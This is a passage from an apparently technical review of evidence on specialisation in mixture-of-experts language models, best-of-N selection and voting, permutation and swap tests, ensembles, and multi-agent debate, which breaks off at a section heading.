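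By default, however, they recorded the router only at the last token of each question. If every question ends in the same way, for example with "Answer:", that token is the same in every domain, and the overlap is weak evidence of how the model processes the rest of a physics problem. At the level of individual tokens, words such as "the" and "which" repeatedly went to committee members, while technical terms went to many different experts. The committee may therefore handle common words and the form of a question rather than everything in each domain. Wang, Xu and colleagues also suggest that load balancing works against this natural concentration, but they did not train models with and without load balancing to test this.

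Herbst, Wermter and Lee conclude in *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) that experts perform narrow tasks. They studied experts' outputs as well as their inputs. For each expert in selected layers of three models, they found the 20 passages that produced its largest weighted outputs. A language model then described the expert's task in one sentence, using these passages and the words that the expert's output made more likely. For example, one expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. A second language model used the descriptions to identify passages that activated an expert, usually with an F1 score above 0.8 (1 means no misses or false alarms).

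Herbst and colleagues also wrote test sentences for 30 experts in OLMoE. For example, one expert should activate on "the" in "the elephant in the room" and promote the word "room". In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the target word. But OLMoE uses only eight experts per token, so this shows little more than that the router chose the expert and its output helped. On sentences written for other experts, the router did not choose the expert being tested in about 80% of cases. Herbst and colleagues call their method causal attribution, but they calculated each expert's contribution without removing the expert. Their results support the claim that experts compute different things, but do not show that the model needs any of them.

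Another of their measures groups the vocabulary into clusters and compares the words an expert promotes with the average for its layer. In late layers, experts differed more from the average with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which they interpret as evidence that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than broad domains. Part of this difference comes from the measure itself, because splitting clusters can increase the measured difference but never reduce it. Suppose an expert promotes only words about bees, while its layer promotes words about bees and wasps equally. The expert looks average if both kinds of word are in one cluster, but specialised if they are in separate clusters.

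Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Lens*, report that one expert can approximate a layer's output in DeepSeekMoE, which has 64 routed experts per layer and normally uses six per token. When they intervened to use only the highest-weighted expert for each token, perplexity rose by about 5%, which is consistent with the redundancy in OLMoE. But the highest-weighted expert changes from token to token, so the result does not mean that one expert can do the work of all 64, and each could still be specialised for the tokens it receives.

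They also compared the activations after a layer with one expert and with six, and found a cosine similarity as high as 0.95. Both sets of activations include the same residual stream, so their similarity can be high even when the expert outputs are very different. For example, if the residual stream is (10, 0), one expert adds (0, 1), and six experts together add (0, −1), the totals are (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.98, although the expert outputs point in opposite directions.

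### Neurons that cut across experts

In November 2026, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, examined the neurons inside the experts of six models. A neuron's score on a set of texts is

score = √(sum over tokens of (p × a)²) × ‖w‖

Here a is the neuron's activity, p is the routing weight of its expert (zero if the router did not select that expert), and ‖w‖ is the length of the vector of weights that carry the neuron's activity to the output. The score is high if the neuron contributes a lot to the layer's output on those texts.

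The study used nine kinds of text, covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code, and selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer. Two separate samples of the same kind of text shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, depending on the model. Different kinds of text shared 15% to 24%, compared with about 6% for random sets of neurons.

Routing alone cannot explain this pattern. If domains differed only in how much they used each expert, the neurons inside an expert would rank in the same order for every domain, and different kinds of text would share 29% to 49% of their top neurons, much more than they did. Different domains therefore use partly different neurons within the same expert. Vocabulary explains some of the pattern but not most of it. When Zhou and colleagues scored neurons only on the few tokens that occurred in every kind of text, the gap between same-domain and cross-domain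 overlap was still 74% to 91% as large.

They also tested whether the models' performance depends on these neurons. Setting the top 10% for code to zero reduced scores on two programming benchmarks to 0.4% or less in all six models. Setting the top 10% for mathematics to zero reduced scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to about 1% or less. Removing a random 10% lowered scores by at most 16 points on any of the nine tasks they tested.

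But they tested each set only on tasks from its own domain, so the losses show importance rather than selectivity. They also did not match the random neurons to the chosen ones by size of contribution.

| Study | Unit | Observation | Intervention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang, Xu and colleagues | Small group of experts | Routing weights in each domain | Masked the group, with no random control |
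| Herbst and colleagues | Expert | Inputs received and words promoted | None |
| Chaudhari and colleagues | Highest-weighted expert for each token | Routing counts and similarity of activations | Used one expert instead of six |
| Zhou and colleagues | Neuron | Size of contributions in each domain | Removed a domain's neurons and tested that domain |

Distinguishing experts from the neurons inside them resolves part of the disagreement. A layer can contain some experts that process common words in every domain and others with narrow tasks, while both kinds contain neurons that matter mainly for one domain. Zhou and colleagues found that the router tends to send a domain's tokens to experts that hold a large share of that domain's neurons, with median correlations of 0.37 to 0.67. This explains how experts can serve several domains and still be used more for some than for others, but it is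 not evidence of selectivity.

### Removing groups of experts

In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) compared how much removing experts from Command A+ harmed its performance on different subjects. The model has 218 billion parameters and uses 8 of 128 routed experts per token. They used routing to choose a family of 16 experts for each of six subjects, and fixed both the families and the criteria before removing anything. A family counted as a module if removing it raised the loss on its own subject by more than a limit set by removing 16 random experts, and raised the loss on every related subject by at most a third as much as on its own. They compared languages only with other languages, and abilities only with other abilities.

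| Family removed | Rise in loss on its own subject | Limit from random experts | Largest rise on a related subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general knowledge and reasoning) |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) |
| General knowledge and reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | Not given |

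Arabic, Spanish and mathematics met both conditions, but only Arabic still met them after allowing for sampling error. Removing the Arabic experts made perplexity on Arabic text six times as high.

The result for mathematics also depended on the measure. Removing the mathematics experts lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on mathematics problems and 11 on general questions, so by this measure the effect was not selective. The test included only 25 mathematics problems, so 16 points is four answers. Removing the code experts made the model worse at predicting code but did not change its score on 60 programming problems.

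The study may also understate specialisation. As Salomone and colleagues describe the procedure, a family is one set of 16 expert numbers, and they remove the experts with those numbers from every layer. But expert 30 in one layer has no particular connection to expert 30 in the next, so a family may combine specialised experts with unrelated ones.

Other evidence for selective experts comes from languages. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) reports that masking early-layer experts exclusive to one language impaired performance in that language, while masking those exclusive to other languages had little effect on it. At a much smaller scale, *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports the effect of removing a single expert while a model completed "The patient was diagnosed with a serious". The probability of "brain"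 fell from 15.6% to 3.9%. The expert mattered for that prediction, but showing that it specialises in medicine would require tests on many medical and non-medical texts.

Some experts matter because much of the model depends on them. Su and colleagues (2025) named these super experts, and Wang, Xu and colleagues distinguish such critical single experts from their own committees. Dixit and colleagues found that removing a single expert from one layer lowered average accuracy over all tasks by 16% from 87.8%, while removing all the others in that layer made no significant difference. They also found that removing the 40 most important experts reduced accuracy on GSM8K to zero, but without results for other tasks, this shows that those experts are important, not that they are selective for the kind of problem in GSM8K.

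The committees may also be important without being selective. Wang, Xu and colleagues masked them one layer at a time in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In three representative layers, this reduced correct answers on MMLU from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and raised the share of questions with no answer from 3% to at least 36%. The missing answers suggest general damage rather than the loss of one subject. However, widely used experts are not always critical. When Salomone and colleagues removed up to 32 of the most widely shared experts in Command A+, accuracy on a set of general questions fell by only about 11 points.

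### Training experts to specialise

Wang, Bhagia and Min designed EMO so that groups of its experts could work without the rest. During training, all tokens in a document must choose their experts from one pool:

1. Average the router's probabilities over all tokens in the document.
2. Put the d experts with the highest averages in the pool.
3. Let each token use its eight highest-ranked experts from the pool.

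The value of d varies randomly between documents, so the model learns to work with pools of different sizes. The method uses no subject labels and relies on most documents staying on one subject. Balancing the load over only a few documents conflicted with the shared pools and made training unstable, so Wang, Bhagia and Min balanced it over a larger and more varied set.

The researchers trained EMO and a standard model with the same architecture on a trillion tokens. For each subject in MMLU and a harder version of it, they kept only the experts that the router favoured on a few examples.

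| Experts kept | Accuracy lost by EMO | Accuracy lost by the standard model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | About 1 point | About 10 points |
| 12.5% | About 3 points | About 15 points |

Performance with random subsets of experts fell quickly towards chance as the subsets got smaller, so EMO's advantage depended at least partly on which experts were kept. Tokens with similar routing in EMO tended to share a topic, such as health or US politics, while in the standard model they tended to share a grammatical type, such as prepositions. The complete EMO model scored slightly lower than the standard one on four of five groups of benchmarks, including 12.0% against 13.9% on GSM8K.

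Keeping only a subset of experts is a sufficiency test. It would also show selectivity if, for example, the history subset did badly on mathematics. Wang, Bhagia and Min also trained a subset of 32 experts separately and put it back into the full model. The full model improved, but not to the level of the subset alone. This is a step towards showing separate modifiability, provided the model's other abilities stayed the same.

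AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, gave experts their functions in advance. They made four copies of every layer in a small language model, one each for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. A router sends each token to one copy in each layer. Training had three stages:

1. Train the experts on 3,055 worked examples, in which another language model had assigned every sentence to one of the four functions.
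2. Freeze the experts and train the router on the same examples.
3. Train everything together on 939,000 general examples.

As a control, they trained a version in which each sentence in the first stage went to a random expert. The table gives average benchmark scores for two starting models.

| Version | OLMo-2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No experts | 37.7 | 35.8 |
| Random assignment in stage 1 | 37.6 | 33.6 |
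| Assignment by function in stage 1 | 38.7 | 36.3 |
| Assignment by function, least relevant expert removed | 39.2 | 37.4 |

Adding four experts with random assignments did not improve on having none, so the extra parameters alone do not explain the gain. But this control randomises only the first stage, and the router still learns its choices afterwards, so it tests the value of the initial assignments, not of learned routing in general.

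Ablation provides some evidence that the experts have different functions, but higher scores do not show this. The ICLR 2026 version of *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* reports substantial drops in performance after removing an expert, and the earlier version specifies that performance fell on benchmarks relevant to that expert. Removing the expert that the researchers judged by intuition to be least relevant to each benchmark instead raised the average score.

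AlKhamissi and colleagues also applied localisers from neuroscience to the finished model. The language localiser mostly selected units in the language expert, and the localiser for demanding tasks mostly selected units in the logic expert. The localiser for social reasoning did not identify the social expert, which the researchers attribute to too few test items. Repeating the ablations on the version with random assignments would show how much of the experts' specialisation came from the labels in the first stage and how much from later training.

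## What repeated sampling and selection achieve without specialisation

A system of several models can outperform each of its members, and get worse when any one is removed, even if all the members do the same job. Sampling several answers from one model and selecting among them is enough to produce both effects, so it is the main alternative explanation for claims that a solver and a checker, or a team of agents, have divided the work.

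### Best-of-N selection

In best-of-N selection, a system draws N answers from the same model and a selector keeps the one it scores highest. Suppose each answer is correct with probability p, the answers are independent, and the selector always recognises a correct answer. The system then fails only if all N answers are wrong, so

success = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.3, one answer succeeds 30% of the time, four succeed 76% of the time and ten succeed 97% of the time. (In a debate, models read each other's answers, so the answers are no longer independent.)

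The formula applies to one problem at a time. If a model always solves 30% of the problems in a set and never solves the rest, its average p is 0.3, but extra samples add nothing. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved problems from the MATH set 27% of the time on average, which would predict 96% success within ten attempts. Applying the formula to each problem's own solve rate gave only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

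A second model helps less if it fails on the same problems as the first. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B.

For the average of N estimates whose errors have a correlation of ρ, the number of independent estimates that would be equally informative is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that when small models made rough estimates of quantities, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. Thirty answers were therefore equivalent to only 1.1 independent ones. For two different models the correlation was 0.591, so answers from 30 different models would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. Panels of models that judge other models' answers have the same weakness. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges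 from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent votes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

Real selectors also make mistakes. Iyengar derived an exact formula for a selector that accepts or rejects each answer and then picks at random among those it accepted. If it accepts a correct answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f, then

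s = τp + f(1 − p)

success = (τp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here s is the probability that the selector accepts an answer, and τp / s is the share of accepted answers that are correct. With p = 0.3, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.2, the selector accepts 41% of answers, and 66% of those are correct. Sampling four answers then gives 58% success instead of 76%, and sampling more cannot raise success above 66%.

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) shows a similar limit in practice. The share of problems with at least one correct answer kept rising as the number of samples grew, but two common selection methods stopped improving before 100 samples. If accepted wrong answers are penalised, more samples can make the system worse. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) explains that a model solves the easy problems within a few attempts, and the selection method is more likely to accept a wrong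 answer on the harder problems that remain.

### Majority voting

A majority vote keeps the most common answer and needs no judgement of correctness. With two possible answers and an odd number of votes k, the probability that the vote is right is

sum from j = (k + 1)/2 to k of C(k, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(k − j)

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose which j votes are right. Five votes raise a success rate of 0.6 to 0.68, but they lower a success rate of 0.3 to 0.16.

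*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports both effects in one model that checked coding agents' work against lists of criteria. On the 80% of criteria where single verdicts were usually right, voting brought accuracy close to 100%. On the rest, accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 0% with nine. The 0% was inevitable because the same nine votes determined which criteria were in this group, but the formula also predicts a decline with fresh votes.

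When there are more than two possible answers, the correct one only has to be the most common to win the vote. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) notes that an answer with 20% of the votes can win if the other 80% all differ. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) shows that the vote settles on the model's most likely answer as the number of samples grows. If that answer is wrong, more votes can't help, but best-of-N selection with a good selector can still succeed as long as the model has some chance of producing a correct answer.

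Voting can also make a group better than its best member without any division of labour. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (Sakai, Song and Larson, 2026) drew 128 answers to each question in a multiple-choice test from one small model and split them into 16 groups of eight, which differed only in the random samples they contained. Each group's answer was the most common one among its eight. The most accurate group scored 35.8% over the whole test, and a vote among the 16 groups scored 40.7%.

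### Four identical copies

Suppose a system consists of four copies of one model and a perfect selector. Removing a copy lowers success by

p(1 − p)^(N − 1)

which is the probability that this copy is right and all the others are wrong.

| Task | Success with four copies | Success with three copies | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard (p = 0.3) | 0.760 | 0.657 | 0.103 |
| Easy (p = 0.9) | 0.9999 | 0.9990 | 0.0009 |

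A researcher who ablated only one copy would find a loss more than 100 times as large on the hard task as on the easy one, and might conclude that the copy specialises in hard problems. The loss is greatest when p = 1/N, which is 0.25 here, and shrinks again on very hard tasks, to below 0.02 at p = 0.02.

Identical copies can therefore have real ablation effects that depend on the task. But every copy has the same row in the ablation effect matrix, so the interaction is zero and there is no reason to expect a double dissociation.

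A single set of recorded answers may still make a copy look specialised. Among 100 problems with p = 0.3, a given copy is the only one to solve 10.3 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. If there are several tasks, chance alone may make copy A look more necessary for one and copy B for another. This pattern should disappear when the copies answer the problems again.

Counting how often each copy supplies the final answer can be just as misleading. If the selector checks the copies in a fixed order and stops at the first correct answer, the first copy supplies the answer to 30% of the hard problems and the fourth to only 10%. Yet removing either copy lowers the share of hard problems solved by the same 0.103, because the later copies can solve many of the problems the first would have answered.

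### Exchangeability and the permutation test

Components are exchangeable if shuffling their labels leaves the joint distribution of their outputs unchanged. Four copies with the same parameters, instructions and inputs are exchangeable by construction, even though their answers often differ. A permutation test checks whether the labels matter in a real system:

1. Choose a statistic in advance, such as the interaction between two components and two tasks.
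2. Run the system on many problems and calculate the statistic.
3. For each problem, shuffle which component has which label, then recalculate the statistic.
4. Repeat this for all possible relabellings, or for a large random sample. The p-value is the share of relabellings with a result at least as extreme as the real one.

Suppose component A catches more errors than component B in each of ten independent runs. Swapping or keeping the two labels in each run gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 relabellings. Only two are as one-sided as the real result, so the p-value is about 0.002.

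Related problems have to be relabelled together, or the test will treat them as independent evidence. *FDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that set up software environments, groups its tasks into 14 families and relabels a whole family at a time, which gives 16,384 relabellings. In one comparison of two models, 24 of them gave a result at least as extreme as the real one, for a p-value of 0.0015.

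A component's memory also has to move with its label. Suppose two identical copies play a game of 20 rounds, and each can read its own earlier moves. If one happens to start with low numbers and stays near them, shuffling the moves separately in each round will produce a very small p-value, even though the copies are exchangeable because either could have started low. The test should instead swap their entire histories. This allows only two possible labellings per run, so the test needs many runs.

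*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses a permutation test within each run and combines the p-values across runs. A small combined p-value is evidence that groups of agents differed in at least some runs, but it does not show that the same agent played the same part in every run.

### The swap test

A swap test puts one component in another's place and measures whether performance falls. The inputs, instructions and position in the sequence belong to the place, while the parameters and perhaps the memory belong to the component. If all of these move together, the swap only relabels the components. In *MAWAM* (2026), which describes a model for coordinating several robots, moving an agent's camera views, role, actions and random noise together only reorders the agents, but changing only its identity code is a real intervention.

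Swapping two identical components should have no effect on average. If a solver and a checker both do worse after exchanging parameters, training has fitted them to different jobs.

When a team of agents runs on one language model, an experimenter can swap the agents' roles instead of their parameters. In *ExRole*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) derived three roles from records of earlier teamwork and gave them to three agents that searched for answers to multi-step questions. Over 3,600 episodes, they varied which agent had which role and the order in which the agents spoke. Agents in the Researcher role searched in 96.6% of their turns, and agents in the Verifier role in 61.3%. Actions differed 48 to 60 times as much between roles as between agents in the same role. With one version of the system, accuracy on the question set MuSiQue averaged 29.2% over all nine arrangements, compared with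 31.5% in the main experiment. The agents were therefore largely interchangeable, and the difference in behaviour came from their roles.

Liu and colleagues also tested a control with mismatched roles, which scored 8.5% on MuSiQue, 23 points below the intended roles. That gap overstates what the right roles contributed, because a team without roles scored 20.0%. The wrong roles seem to lower the score themselves, as a misleading replacement value can in an ablation. A swap test therefore needs a neutral replacement as well as a mismatched one. On HotpotQA, another question set, mismatched roles scored higher than the intended ones (33.5% against about 30%).

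Researchers can also exchange the connections between agents. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) reports that replacing a team's roles with those learned for another domain usually lowered accuracy more than replacing its connections did. The exception was MuSiQue, where replacing the connections lowered accuracy by 5.4 points, compared with an average of 0.4 on five other datasets.

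### The budget-matched control

A budget-matched control gives one repeatedly sampled model the same resources as the structured system. Suppose a solution takes 2,000 tokens and a check takes 1,000. A system that writes and checks four solutions uses 12,000 tokens, enough for six unchecked solutions. The control should therefore take a majority vote over six solutions instead of four.

Equal numbers of tokens mean equal computation only if the models are the same size. Iyengar multiplies the number of tokens by the number of parameters to compare computation, and uses other formulas for price and delay. Which system performs better may depend on the measure, so researchers should choose the measure in advance.

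The control also needs a sensible rule for allocating its budget. In Iyengar's experiments, every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, fell at least 2.5 percentage points short of the best allocation in at least one setting. A structured system could therefore seem 2.5 points better only because the control used a poor rule. Researchers can avoid this by tuning both systems on a separate set of problems.

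| Test | Result for identical copies | What another result would mean | What it would leave open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permutation test | Labels make no difference | The components differ consistently | Whether they do different jobs or the same job with different errors |
| Swap test | No loss | A component suits its place better than its replacement does | Whether the replacement does active harm |
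| Budget-matched control | No advantage over sampling one copy | The structure adds more than extra samples would | Whether it adds specialised parts, more varied answers or better selection |

If the structured system performs no better than the control, its parts may still be specialised, but any division of work between them has not improved performance.

### Ensembles and specialists

Engineers often train several networks for the same task from different random starting weights and combine their predictions. *Deep Ensembles* (2019) reports that such networks have good accuracy but vary in their predictions. These differences are fixed once training ends, so a network that mistakes a particular image of a cat for a dog will do so every time. A permutation test with enough images would therefore distinguish the networks, even though they were all trained for the same task.

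*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) measured such differences by the share of inputs on which two members predict different classes. It compared separately trained digit-recognition networks with BatchEnsemble, a less resource-intensive method in which the members share most of their weights and each has a few multipliers of its own. The separately trained networks disagreed substantially and had dissimilar weights. BatchEnsemble's members hardly ever disagreed, so their separate multipliers did not make them meaningfully different.

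On a set of small photographs, the separately trained ensemble reached 95.2% accuracy and a single network reached 94.1%, so a typical member performs nearly as well alone as the whole ensemble does. Testing every member on every sub-task is a good way to distinguish an ensemble from a team of specialists, because the specialists' scores should depend much more on the sub-task.

Members of an ensemble can differ in importance too. Suppose model X solves problems 1 to 5 out of ten, and model Y solves problems 4 to 8. A system with three copies of X, one copy of Y and a perfect selector solves eight problems. It still solves all eight if one copy of X is removed, but only five if Y is removed. Removing Y has a larger effect because Y has no duplicate, even though both models do the same job equally well.

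Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, describe a case that even a swap test could misread. They define an ensemble's diversity as

diversity = (average loss of the members) − (loss of their combined prediction)

Suppose the right answer is 5 and two members output 2 and 8. Their average is right, but each member has a squared error of 9, so the diversity is 9. Removing the first member changes the output to 8, as does replacing it with a copy of the second. The members therefore differ consistently, the system needs both, and neither can replace the other. Yet both predict the same quantity, with opposite offsets. If the offsets are constant, subtracting them before the swap would show that the members don't otherwise differ.

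Jeffares and colleagues found that networks developed such offsets when trained together to lower the loss of their combined prediction. This added diversity did not help on new data. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, independent training gave better results for all eight network designs they tested. With five copies of one design, accuracy was 68.1% after independent training and 62.7% after joint training.

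### The selector as a component

The generators in a best-of-N system can be identical while the selector does a different job. In the four-copy example with p = 0.3, replacing the perfect selector with a random choice lowers success from 0.76 to 0.30, while removing a generator lowers it only to 0.66. The system therefore depends on selection, but the selector need not be a specialised component. A majority vote is a fixed rule without parameters, and a judge may be the generator with different instructions. A trained verifier is a better candidate for a specialised component because it has its own parameters.

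One swap test would replace the trained verifier with the model it was trained from, keeping the instructions the same. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a suitable system, in which the generator and the verifier both started as Qwen3-8B. If the original model selects worse than the trained verifier, and the trained verifier is no better than the original at generating answers, then training has specialised the verifier, although the generators could still be interchangeable.

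In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, training a model to solve problems did not improve its ability to check its own solutions, but training it to check them did improve its solving. This meets only half of Sternberg's condition for separate modifiability, which requires that each ability can be changed without changing the other.

A selector can choose a right answer only if at least one of the sampled responses is right. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), a majority vote over 16 responses was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one response was right in 87.7%. A perfect selector could therefore have improved on the majority vote by at most 9.3 percentage points.

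A selector's results also depend on how easy the errors are to detect. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 verifiers with 15 generators and found that wrong answers from stronger generators were harder to detect, partly because they contained fewer obvious errors such as self-contradictions. An unchanged verifier can therefore seem to get worse when the generator improves, which is another reason to test the verifier on a fixed set of answers.

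### Riedl's guessing game

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) studies whether agents that run on the same language model develop different roles. Ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't see each other's guesses or know how many agents there are.

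Identical strategies can get stuck. If the target is 125, ten guesses of 12 add up to 120 and ten guesses of 13 add up to 130, so the agents need to guess different numbers. Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions:

- **Plain:** The agents get the rules and advice to guess the midpoint of the remaining range.
- **Persona:** Each agent also gets a description of a person, such as an engineer in Berlin who likes classical music.
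- **ToM (theory of mind):** The agents get personas and an instruction to consider what others might guess and to complement them.

Comparing ToM with Plain therefore changes two things at once. Only the comparison with Persona isolates the instruction to think about others.

Riedl's measures divide information into the three types defined in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026). Unique information is available from only one source, redundant information from either of two, and synergistic information only from both together. If two people each toss a fair coin, whether the coins match is synergistic information, because neither coin alone reveals anything about it.

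For each guess, Riedl subtracted an equal share of the target and recorded whether the result was relatively high or low. The group error V is the total of the guesses minus the target. With X for an agent's guess and I for mutual information, the measures were:

| Measure | Calculation | What a positive result means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergence capacity | Synergistic information in two agents' guesses about both of their next guesses | The pair's future depends on the combination of their guesses |
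| Practical criterion | I(V now; V next) − sum over agents of I(X now; V next) | The group error predicts its own future better than the agents' separate contributions do |
| Coalition test | I₃: information in three agents' guesses about the next V. G₃: I₃ minus the figure for the best pair | I₃: the guesses are linked to the group's result. G₃: the third agent adds information |
| Differentiation | Comparison of statistical models with and without a separate average or trend for each agent | The agents differ consistently |

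Such estimates tend to be too high when there are few rounds, so Riedl compared them with data shuffled in two ways. In the first, Riedl shuffled the guesses among the agents within each round, which preserves the round's total but breaks the link between each guess and the agent that made it. In the second, Riedl shuffled blocks of two rounds, which keeps the agents aligned within a block but breaks longer patterns.

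Success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions. Synergy appeared in all three, with significant emergence capacity in 37% of Plain groups, 44% of Persona groups and 18% of ToM groups. The practical criterion gave weaker evidence. It was significant in only about 3.5% of individual groups, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, although the combined tests were highly significant.

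I₃ was clearly positive only in the ToM condition, where G₃ was about zero. Riedl concludes that the ToM prompt aligned the agents with the group's goal, mostly through simple pairwise relationships. Consistent differences between agents were more common with personas than without, and most common in the ToM condition.

Four other models gave a more mixed picture. In the table, each cell gives the percentages for Plain, Persona and ToM in that order.

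| Model | Groups with significant differences between agents | Groups that found the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86 / 92 / 80 | 11 / 14 / 5.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 68 / 77 / 86 | 53 / 59 / 61 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64 / 77 / 86 | 60 / 75 / 71 |
| Qwen3 | 89 / 94 / 97 | 51 / 71 / 58 |

Agents with identical prompts differed significantly in 64% to 89% of Plain groups. Riedl attributes these differences to random variation and drift. Each agent's prompt lists its own earlier guesses, so a chance difference in one round can influence later rounds. Llama-3.1-8B agents differed in most groups but rarely found the target, so differences alone do not make a group effective.

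Synergy does not establish specialisation either. The two coins are exchangeable, yet together they carry information that neither carries alone. Copies of a model that produce independent random outputs can supply synergistic information in the same way. Riedl and Rosas argue that cloned parts can supply only redundant information, which is true if the parts' outputs are identical but not in general.

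Riedl's evidence that coordination improves performance is also limited. In the groups' first ten rounds, neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but the combination did (p = 0.014). The estimated benefit of the ToM prompt through increased synergy was not quite significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.053).

Riedl assigned the conditions at random, so the results are good evidence that personas make agents differ more consistently. They do not show that a group needs a particular agent or that another agent could not replace it. Neither any specific persona nor the variety of personas in a group had a detectable effect on success, which suggests that the agents may have been replaceable.

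Riedl did not ablate or swap the agents. Ablation would be hard to interpret in this game, because removing an agent also removes its number from the total. A swap test would be more informative. A researcher could exchange two agents' personas partway through a game while leaving their guess histories in place, and do the reverse in a separate copy of the game. If the agents' tendencies to guess high or low moved with the histories, the apparent roles would come from earlier guesses rather than from the personas.

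## Debating agents and simulated perspectives in language models

In a multi-agent debate, several language-model agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. A single model's written reasoning can resemble a debate when it proposes a solution, objects to it and tries another. In either case, one model could produce all of the text by doing the same job repeatedly, even if the text looks like a division of labour between solvers and checkers.

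### What debating agents share

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Each agent answers the question independently.
2. Each agent reads the answers from the previous round, including its own, and writes a new one.
3. The agents repeat step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The most common answer in the last round wins.

In some versions, each agent reads only a few of the others, or a central agent combines all the answers.

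Debating agents usually run on the same model. In that case they have identical parameters and differ only through random sampling, as Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*. They also share the same training loss, and they receive no gradients during an ordinary debate because the model isn't being trained. Only the context, the text an agent has read and written so far, is specific to each agent. Some designers add role prompts, which make the contexts differ from the start but leave the parameters the same. The main exceptions are teams built from different models or from separately trained copies of one model, such as the generators and critics of Subramaniam and colleagues.

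### Debate compared with voting

A debate with no rounds of revision is a majority vote, so comparing the two shows what the exchange of answers adds. Choi and colleagues tested five agents on seven benchmarks, using nine versions of debate that differed in length and in which agents read each other's answers. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | One agent | Best version of debate | Vote without debate |
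| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 73.8 | 76.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0 | 69.9 | 72.4 |

Debate beat a single agent, but voting on the agents' first answers did better than debate and used less computation. For Qwen, voting's advantage came from arithmetic, where it scored 99% and the version of debate with the best overall average scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, voting averaged 73.2% and that version of debate averaged 73.4%. For Llama, voting stayed about 2 points ahead even without arithmetic.

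To explain the results, Choi and colleagues model each agent as holding a count for every possible answer. The agent gives an answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the total count. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's count for each time it read that answer.

Suppose five agents all start with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, so each is right with probability 0.6. If three of the five answer correctly, the counts become 6 and 4, and the probability stays at 0.6. If four are right, it rises to 0.7, and if only two are right, it falls to 0.5. With a for the count of the right answer, S for the total count and n for the number of answers read, the expected probability after a round is

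(a + n × a/S) / (S + n) = a/S

which is the probability before the round. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value is called a martingale. A gambler's money in a fair game is an example: it goes up and down, but the gambler should expect neither a gain nor a loss. In the experiments, the average accuracy of individual agents stayed roughly level from round to round, as the model predicts.

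The final vote can still get worse. In the example, the vote is right 68% of the time before any debate and 67% of the time after one round, because all five agents have then read the same answers and their errors are more likely to coincide. This small loss does not explain why Qwen's arithmetic score fell from 99% on the first vote to 67% after three rounds of debate in which every agent read all the others.

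Choi and colleagues also tried to steer debates towards correct answers. In one variant, agents kept any answer that matched the previous majority, and in another they copied the majority 30% of the time. In two-round debates where every agent read all the others' responses, both variants raised Qwen's average from 73.3% to about 76%, still slightly below plain voting. Locking in each correct answer once an agent produced it raised the average above 80%, but this requires knowing the correct answers in advance.

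### The case for debate

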